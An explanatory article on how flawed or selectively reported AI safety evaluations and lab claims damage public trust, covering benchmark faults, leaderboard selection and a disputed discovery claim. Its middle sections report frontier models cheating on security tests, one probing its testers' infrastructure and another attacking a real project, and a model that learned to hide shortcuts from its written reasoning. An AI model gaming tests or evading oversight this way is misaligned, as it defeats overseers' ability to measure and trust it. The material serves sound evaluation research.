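# Credibility shocks and public trust in AI safety evaluations and lab claims

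## What a credibility shock is and how safety claims reach the public

A credibility shock is the public discovery that evidence people relied on was flawed, selectively reported or manipulated. In artificial intelligence (AI), that evidence is often a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model can do or tends to do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. It can also be a lab claim, which is a public statement by an AI company about what its model can do, how safe it is or what it has discovered. Companies cite this evidence when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to depend on it too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses standardised tests to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

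An invented case shows how a credibility shock can happen. A company called Larkfield wants to know whether its new model could help someone work with dangerous viruses. Its staff ask the model 200 written questions about laboratory problems. The model gets 21% right, compared with 45% for human specialists, and Larkfield announces that the model scored too low to need extra safeguards. Seven months later, when the model has been on sale for half a year, an outside researcher obtains the grading program and finds that it cut off every answer after 150 words. The model tends to explain first and conclude last, so the program had been marking correct answers wrong. With the cut-off removed, the model scores 58%.

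Larkfield's questions form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Because they test for a harmful skill, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) would also call them a dangerous capability evaluation. Larkfield published the score in a system card, the document a company issues with a model to report its tests and safety decisions. The researcher who found the fault was acting alone. Outside checks, when they happen, more often come from a third-party evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or checks its claims.

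### From test to public belief

Between the test and the public there are several rewritings, and at each one somebody drops a qualification or adds a conclusion.

| Stage | The claim in the Larkfield case | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The grading program accepted 42 of 200 answers from one version of the model, with one attempt per question | |
| Score | The model scores 21%, specialists 45% | The test conditions drop out |
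| System card | The model gives no meaningful help with dangerous viruses | Larkfield adds a judgement about risk |
| News report | AI can't help make bioweapons, tests find | One model becomes "AI", one test becomes all tests |
| Public belief | Experts have checked, and the danger isn't real | Doubt disappears |

Problems can arise before a test produces a score. How well a model does depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance; a capable model given clumsy instructions and no tools may look harmless. Other faults, such as contamination and cheating, push the score up. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. A partial defence is a holdout set, test items kept from the developer so that someone else can check the score independently. Cheating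 means reaching the test's goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or the designers did not intend.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference, even though it looks like an instrument reading, because treating a number as evidence of ability presupposes a theory of what it means to be able to do the task. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that scores 82%. For the five widely used benchmark set-ups the paper covers, nobody has assessed the grading in a way that would let a reader convert that 82% into a share of the intended ability. Larkfield's 21% had the same defect, because it measured the model and the grading program together and nobody had checked the program.

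A system card may give a verdict on what a model can do without fully describing the tests behind it. McCaslin and colleagues find that companies' reports frequently omit basic methodological details, and that companies sometimes alter a published benchmark substantially without clearly explaining how. A reader who sees a low score may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the skill or the testers failed to bring it out. Concluding that a model can't do something because it failed a test is a further leap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release.

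Researchers outside the companies also leave out qualifiers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited some 18,500 academic papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the researchers had tested particular models. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering. Only 2.2% of abstracts on such models disclosed the setting. In the paper's hypothetical example, a clinical study tests a small, cheap model with reasoning off, no tools and no web search, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", though nobody has lied.

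Readers often overlook precise caveats too. METR (2026), a third-party evaluator, estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note, a METR researcher complained that many people overstate the precision of such numbers, and admitted to having no idea whether the true value was nearer three and a half hours or six and a half. A colleague, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" (quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson).

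The best measurements of how exaggeration enters science news come from health research, so they apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest that much of it starts in press releases rather than with reporters. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. Depending on the type of claim, 33% to 40% of the releases went further than the paper. When a release exaggerated, 58% to 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% to 18% when it didn't. The study is observational, and press officers and reporters may both be prone to overstate the same findings. But exaggerated releases did not attract significantly more coverage, which weakens the argument that exaggeration is needed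 to get press attention.

Slant in news coverage often begins in the paper itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) followed 41 medical trials from abstract to press release to news. In 17 of them, the abstract's conclusion contained "spin", an emphasis on the treatment's benefits that the results did not support, and in 16 of those 17 the press release and the news story repeated it. Among the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three press releases introduced it. If the same is true of AI safety claims, the wording of the system card matters more than what a company tells journalists afterwards.

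*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested the last step, from news to belief. The researchers gave 900 members of an online patient community a news story about a drug, either as originally published or rewritten without spin and with cautions added. Readers rated the chance that the drug would help patients on a scale from 0 to 10. For stories about late-stage trials, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. In the two trials that used stories about earlier research, the gaps were 1.7 and 1.8 points. The readers were mostly women over 50 who had volunteered, and each saw a single story, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI news, though the finding that wording affects belief is more likely to.

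### Four kinds of fault

Larkfield's broken grading program is compatible with four quite different accounts of how Larkfield behaved.

It may have been an honest error that staff missed despite making the checks competent testers make. Or it may have been carelessness, if nobody read even a handful of the graded answers because the launch was a week away. McCaslin and colleagues describe company staff and outside evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of mistakes and misjudgements.

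Selective reporting is a different problem. If Larkfield had graded the answers twice, with and without the cut-off, and published only the lower score, that score would have been genuine but misleading. McCaslin and colleagues point to a real form of this, in which a company reports results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, so readers never learn what the model could do if someone bypassed them. One protection is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated, unalterable record of a study's questions, methods and decision rules before the results are known.

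Fabrication means inventing results or rigging the test that produces them. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests and data for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it. Merck's conduct, as they describe it, is closer to selective reporting, which can do as much harm as fabrication. It exposed many patients to serious heart risks.

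Outsiders can usually identify a flaw in a claim long before they can tell whether it was intentional. Yavchitz and colleagues therefore defined spin to include both intentional and unintentional slant, and Gringras and Salahshoor use the word "misrepresentation" but say they are not accusing individual researchers of bad faith. A critic can show that Larkfield's 21% was wrong from the grading program alone, but would need emails, logs or witnesses to show that Larkfield knew it was wrong.

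### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that trust. Either can change without the other, and a shock makes this easy to see. On the day the researcher published the fault, trust in Larkfield fell, but its testing was just as bad as it had been the day before.

After a shock, companies and institutions turn to trust repair, which is anything done to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology, explanation, correction or reform. Suppose Larkfield apologises, hires a respected spokesperson and regains public approval, while its staff still trust grading programs they have never checked. The repair has worked by the usual measures of reputation, but it has made things worse because people are again relying on tests that may miss a dangerous model and have stopped looking for the fault. The aim should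 be what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "well-calibrated trust", which rises and falls with the quality of the evidence.

Calibration also rules out too little trust. Larkfield might rebuild its testing from scratch and still find that nobody believes its next warning. Doubt might also spread to a rival company whose tests were sound all along. This is spillover, a loss of trust in people, work or institutions that were not at fault. How the news comes out may matter too. Larkfield could have found the bug itself and made a self-report, disclosing the flaw before others exposed it.

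### Why safety evidence is unusually exposed

Developers often test their own models. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company that must judge whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it, because developers grant them access through private contracts and can influence what they test, when they test it, and what they publish. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The evaluators also have their own credibility problems. Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports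 concern in California about their conflicts of interest. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI.

Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the settings or the prompt. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half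 the cases. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general. Safety tests may well be harder to repeat, since some of the secrecy is justified. Full details of a test about viruses, for example, could help someone who wants to cause harm.

AI companies also have a financial interest in the results. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that the companies that build and sell AI also design and promote the evaluations, which serve as marketing, a governance tool and evidence for or against regulation. A reassuring result lets a launch go ahead, but errors that produce one are the easiest to miss, because a faulty grading program and a harmless model both give a low score. Somebody would have checked the grading that afternoon if Larkfield's model had scored 90%, but nobody had a reason to check a score of 21%.

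Flaws can also overstate danger. A contaminated test or a lenient grader makes a model look more skilled than it is. The METR researcher concedes that it is hard to write automatically gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because developers train their models extensively on such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a hostile and contested critique, objects that METR took its human comparison times from a very small and biased sample. Alarming results can also advertise a model's power or support a case for regulation. If they are wrong, a company may hold back a useful product, or a legislature may work on a risk that doesn't exist. McCaslin and colleagues want reporting good enough to prevent both excessive and insufficient caution.

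There is little direct evidence on how the public responds when an AI safety claim is discredited, beyond a few recent cases, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and opinion polls about AI and the companies that make it. Most of what researchers know about credibility shocks comes from retracted papers and failed replications in science, accounting scandals, and medicine, and it applies to AI by analogy. These analogies have important limits. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies' financial accounts get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. Studies of health news could measure exaggeration only because they could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, whereas a system card is often the fullest account of an AI test that outsiders ever see.

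## Establishing what went wrong with a test or claim

Once the fault in Larkfield's grading program is public, most of the argument will be about whether the company lied. An investigator can establish a good deal without settling that. Five questions help, in roughly this order:

1. Was the result wrong? Rerunning the test or regrading the saved answers often settles this. A result can also be accurate and still fail to support the claim that someone built on it.
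2. In which direction was it wrong? Some tests have flaws that raise the score and others that lower it.
3. Who knew, and when? The answer may have to wait for internal records.
4. Who found out? A rival, a paid evaluator and the company itself have different reasons for looking and different interests in what they find.
5. Which other claims rest on the same part? The same questions, grading program, data or method may lie behind results that nobody has complained about.

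Larkfield can answer the first two questions with an afternoon of regrading. The error hid a dangerous skill, so Larkfield has to reconsider its decision to release the model without extra safeguards. The third question has no answer yet. On the fourth, an outsider found the fault, which suggests that Larkfield's own checks weren't working. To answer the fifth, investigators need to look at every other test that Larkfield graded with the same program, including its tests of earlier models.

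### Broken and contaminated tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, three to each problem, and removed the bad ones. AI companies came to quote their models' scores on it at nearly every major launch as a measure of how well the models could do software work.

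By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

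OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct answers are one cause of such failures. The other 362 problems can't have tests that reject everything, since o3 solved them consistently, but they may have tests that are too lenient, which the audit wasn't designed to catch. So 16.4% is best treated as a minimum for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records the research organisation's previous estimate of the error rate as 5–10%, well below that minimum.

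Tests that reject good fixes lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. It had GPT-5 question three other models (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about the benchmark's problems, adapting its approach over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the official solutions, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks. There were also signs that contamination was affecting results. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

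The net error for any given model is unknown. If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, a model with no memory of the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that. A gain of a point or two might then reflect better programming or better recall, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

There is no sign that anyone hid these faults. OpenAI found them in a benchmark it had built, and it published examples of contamination in its own model and in its competitors' models. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same, recommending the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

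OpenAI withdrew that advice less than five months later. Its July 2026 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. An automated filter screened every task and flagged 286. A review led by AI agents then judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass, so errors in this benchmark, too, could raise scores as well as lower them.

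Both benchmarks were built by turning old code changes, and the tests that programmers had written to check those particular changes, into exam questions. OpenAI names this process as a cause in its second audit. If it had asked in February which other benchmarks were built this way, it would have found the one it was about to recommend.

### Models that cheat

Even a well-made test gives a false score if the model finds a way round it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules set out which systems it may attack. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to get round those rules without being prompted to.

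Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs. If those runs are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. That range includes the rates for both other OpenAI models, so the order of the three is uncertain. AISI did not find that more capable models cheated more, and it thinks the way a company trains its models matters a good deal.

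These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI staff read the transcripts for every capability result the institute publishes, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated any of them. To count attempts, AISI used a language model to read each run, and refined this monitor against examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

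Testers have tried asking models whether they knew they were cheating, but this works badly. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but called it permitted, and may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, helps only somewhat. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides for itself when to reason in writing, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no hint of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

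A mistake by AISI staff contributed to one security alert. They had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, which meant a score of zero would not have measured the model's skill. The model kept trying until it attempted to reach the institute's testing infrastructure from outside, which set off the alert. The attempt failed and did no damage. This was separate from the July 2026 incident, in which another model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests.

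METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating undermined METR's estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task that it completes half the time), because the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
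|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

Each treatment has a defect. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

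METR still assessed the risk, and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Anyone checking that conclusion therefore has to check OpenAI's scores, because the conclusion no longer depends much on the independent measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood the review to concern confidential information and reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

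Probably few people were misled, because METR published all three estimates along with its reasons for distrusting them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that OpenAI had also described the model's rule-breaking in its own system card. The danger came afterwards, when anyone who wanted a frightening or calming number could quote just one of the estimates.

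### A good result that stops being good news

Safety staff who read a model's reasoning rely on a link between what it writes and what it does, which training can break. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

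Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement in behaviour. The count would have been accurate and repeatable, but it would no longer have measured how often the model took shortcuts, because the penalty had given the model a reason to stop mentioning them. Google found this error itself and offered it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Every safety check on that training run that depended on reading the reasoning would need a second look, whatever its subject.

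The episode also affects how to interpret the cheating results. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught and reported it, and by OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Consistent with this worry, Transformer mentions that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. It may have been worse at noticing tests, or it may have noticed them without writing that down. A drop in recorded misbehaviour is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that misbehaviour is still being recorded.

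### Selective reporting

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Meta promoted it partly on a high score on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model 11 points ahead about 52%.

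Meta's launch announcement gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, according to a reader who quoted it in a comment on thezvi, a newsletter about AI. The downloadable model was a different version. The Decoder (2025) reported on 12 April that this version came 32nd when LMArena added it to its rankings, though very small margins separated many of the models on the list.

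Within days, LMArena told users in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to suit human preferences. It released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers, and said that it would tighten its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, in Meta's favour, that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". However, readers couldn't tell from the name that the score did not apply to the version they could download.

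At the same time, Meta faced the more serious accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI division, as writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to software set-ups that still needed stabilising.

In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is fairly strong evidence because it came from a senior insider, but LeCun was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach to AI. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also notes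 that he had recently said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His remarks support the charge that the team chose a different version for each test, but not the charge that it trained on the answers. People who cite them as a general confession are conflating the two charges.

The score of 1417 was probably a fair measurement of the version that LMArena's visitors voted on. But it overstated the quality of the product, and Meta's staff must have known which version they had submitted. By LeCun's account, the problem affected all the scores in the launch announcement, not just the one from LMArena. If he is right, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

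#### The best of 27

About three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader charge in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined data on 2 million LMArena contests involving 243 models and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and let only the best one appear on the leaderboard. They counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta on the site between January and March 2025. Meta tested all of its 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 then made a single model public, in second place.

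To see why this matters, suppose that all 27 versions were equally good. Each one's measured score is its true level plus an error, which depends on the visitors and questions it happened to meet. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 independent versions does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. The expected score of the highest, in standard errors above the true level, is

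E[max] = ∫ 27 · z · φ(z) · Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the proportion of it lying below z. The company can therefore expect to publish a score about two standard errors too high, although each of the 27 measurements was fair and no version was better than the others. Most of the benefit comes early. The best of two versions is expected to land 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.25.

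The gain in rating points depends on the number of votes, and the two sides disagree sharply about its size. Singh and colleagues found large gains in a simulation, though their summary box gives about 100 points for 10 versions while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing 11 by 2.25 implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 27 versions would gain about 10 points.

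*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes LMArena's case, traces most of the gap to differences in real quality, rather than luck, among the simulated versions. The size of the gain depended on how large the researchers had chosen to make those differences. Picking a version that really is better doesn't falsify its score, provided the company releases that version. LMArena's argument about the size of the bias from luck alone is the stronger one. The effect of luck also shrinks as visitors keep voting. If a version has a 10-point lucky lead after 3,000 votes and then collects 9,000 new ones, the lead should shrink to about 2.5 points.

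Singh and colleagues also tested the strategy by submitting the same model to LMArena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who published the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

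A bias of 10 or even 20 points is too small to explain Llama 4's fall from second place to 32nd. The use of a customised version probably explains most of the fall, and chance rather little.

Calculations cannot settle the parts of the dispute that concern fairness and disclosure. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found that no academic laboratory had tested a private model during their study, and inferred that only some providers knew they could. LMArena's first reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison. In it, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this did not address the most interesting accusation, that companies can test dozens of models and leave the poor scores unpublished.

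Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals' models. They disclose this in the paper. LMArena was defending its own product, but it promised that when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time.

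#### Selection without a culprit

Private testing makes the problem worse, but any ranking has some of it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries. Whichever model ranks first has probably had some luck with the benchmark's 500 problems, and they estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, typically by 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Their analysis puts 13 models in the leading group, with no clear winner. A company that announced one of those records may have been wrong about being ahead even if it did nothing improper.

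The figure of two standard errors also assumes that the 27 errors are independent. That is reasonable on LMArena, where different visitors judge each version. On a benchmark with fixed questions, closely related versions tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and a company gains less by trying many of them. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead has to be before it counts as evidence that a company is ahead. For 27 related versions, the required lead was the same as for between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions were. Because outsiders can't see the private versions to measure their similarity, Yang and Chen made different assumptions about it and calculated how many hidden attempts there could be before a published lead stopped counting as evidence.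 Of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to count as evidence even if nobody had tested anything in private.

A critic who suspects selective reporting should ask the company how many versions it tested and how uncertain each score was. With those figures, anyone can estimate how much reporting only the best score could have inflated the result. Advance registration would put the number of versions on record before the results came in.

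### Undisclosed interests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024 to measure the abilities of the best models. OpenAI had paid for it, but the public learned this only when OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model, and Epoch AI still didn't explain what OpenAI could see. After contributors and researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

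None of this shows that any score was wrong, since a company can hold the answers to a test and keep them away from its models. But it makes OpenAI's scores weaker evidence, because readers who had assumed that no AI company could see the problems now had to trust OpenAI not to misuse them. Any distortion would most likely favour OpenAI over competitors who had never seen the material. Even without training on the answers, a developer that can run a test as often as it likes can keep whichever design choices raise the score. The 50 held-back solutions would let Epoch AI compare a model's results on those problems with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

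Epoch AI and OpenAI both knew about OpenAI's involvement, which is unusually clear here because their contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing it publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the launch of o3. The contract is a weaker excuse for not telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems, because Epoch AI acknowledges that it was free to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work. It also acknowledges that many of them were unaware of the details, and it promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

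A reader of any benchmark result can reasonably ask who paid for the test, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers. The same questions apply to the further set of even harder problems that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI had commissioned. An evaluator who publishes this information in advance leaves much less for anyone to discover later.

### A disputed discovery

A lab's claim about a discovery is harder to check than a score, because it tends to combine several claims. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Anthropic was claiming that the system exists, that it was new, and that Claude found it. Many readers probably also assumed that the system was important, although as of early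 October nobody knew what it did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed part of this. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

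If that is true, it rules out the two most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have leaked into the result. It doesn't rule out Mestre's explanation, because Anthropic's biologists could have steered the search towards a promising place without seeing anyone's transcripts. Mestre's account weakens the claim to have been first, and perhaps the claim that Claude found the enzyme system. It doesn't cast doubt on the system itself, since if two groups found it separately, that is some evidence that it is real.

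Anthropic has the records that would settle most of this. The dated instructions that staff gave the 950 agents would show how much of the search people had planned. Access logs would show whether anyone had opened the Copenhagen team's conversations, and Anthropic could search the training data for text from them. The Copenhagen team would have to show from its own dated files what it had found and when it told Claude. Until someone independent has seen both sets of records, an outsider can fairly say only that the priority and the degree of autonomy are in dispute.

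The answer matters beyond this one enzyme. Anthropic's assurance about transcripts covers every scientist who discusses unpublished work with Claude, so a failure of that assurance would matter to people with no interest in CRISPR. If the problem was unacknowledged human guidance, people would have reason to doubt other announcements in which a company says its staff had to do little.

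## Estimating how far doubt will spread

Once investigators know what failed at Larkfield, they can ask which other results people will stop believing and which ones people should stop believing, as there may be little overlap between the two.

Doubt can spread through a shared method, a shared institution or suspicion about motives. Suppose two other companies mark their tests with Larkfield's grading program. Their scores may contain the same error however careful their staff are, and regrading will show whether they do. A shared institution gives weaker grounds for doubt. The staff who missed the cut-off also ran Larkfield's tests of hacking skill, so a reader has some reason to wonder what else they missed, even if a different program marked those tests. Suspicion about motives spreads furthest, and no single rerun can resolve it. Larkfield's error let it launch on time, and every AI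 company wants to launch on time, so a reader may start to distrust reassuring scores from companies that share neither staff nor software with Larkfield.

The best measurements of how far doubt spreads come from scientific retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. These measurements apply to AI only by analogy, but researchers have studied enough retractions to estimate doubts about a topic separately from doubts about a person.

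### Doubt about neighbouring work

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) measured how the withdrawal of 1,104 biomedical papers affected citations to about 60,000 already published papers on closely related topics. The study matched topics by keyword and excluded any paper that shared an author with the withdrawn one. After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by 5.7% relative to some 110,000 comparison papers printed next to them in the same journals. Across the main analyses the loss was 5 to 10%, and it grew over the years with no sign of recovery. Citations to the withdrawn papers themselves fell by 69%.

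The effect on related papers depended heavily on the reason for the retraction. When a journal had withdrawn a paper whose results still stood, for instance because the publisher had printed it twice, related papers lost no citations. Among the 589 retractions that left a paper's results unusable, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations when the cause was deliberate deception and none on average when it was an honest mistake.

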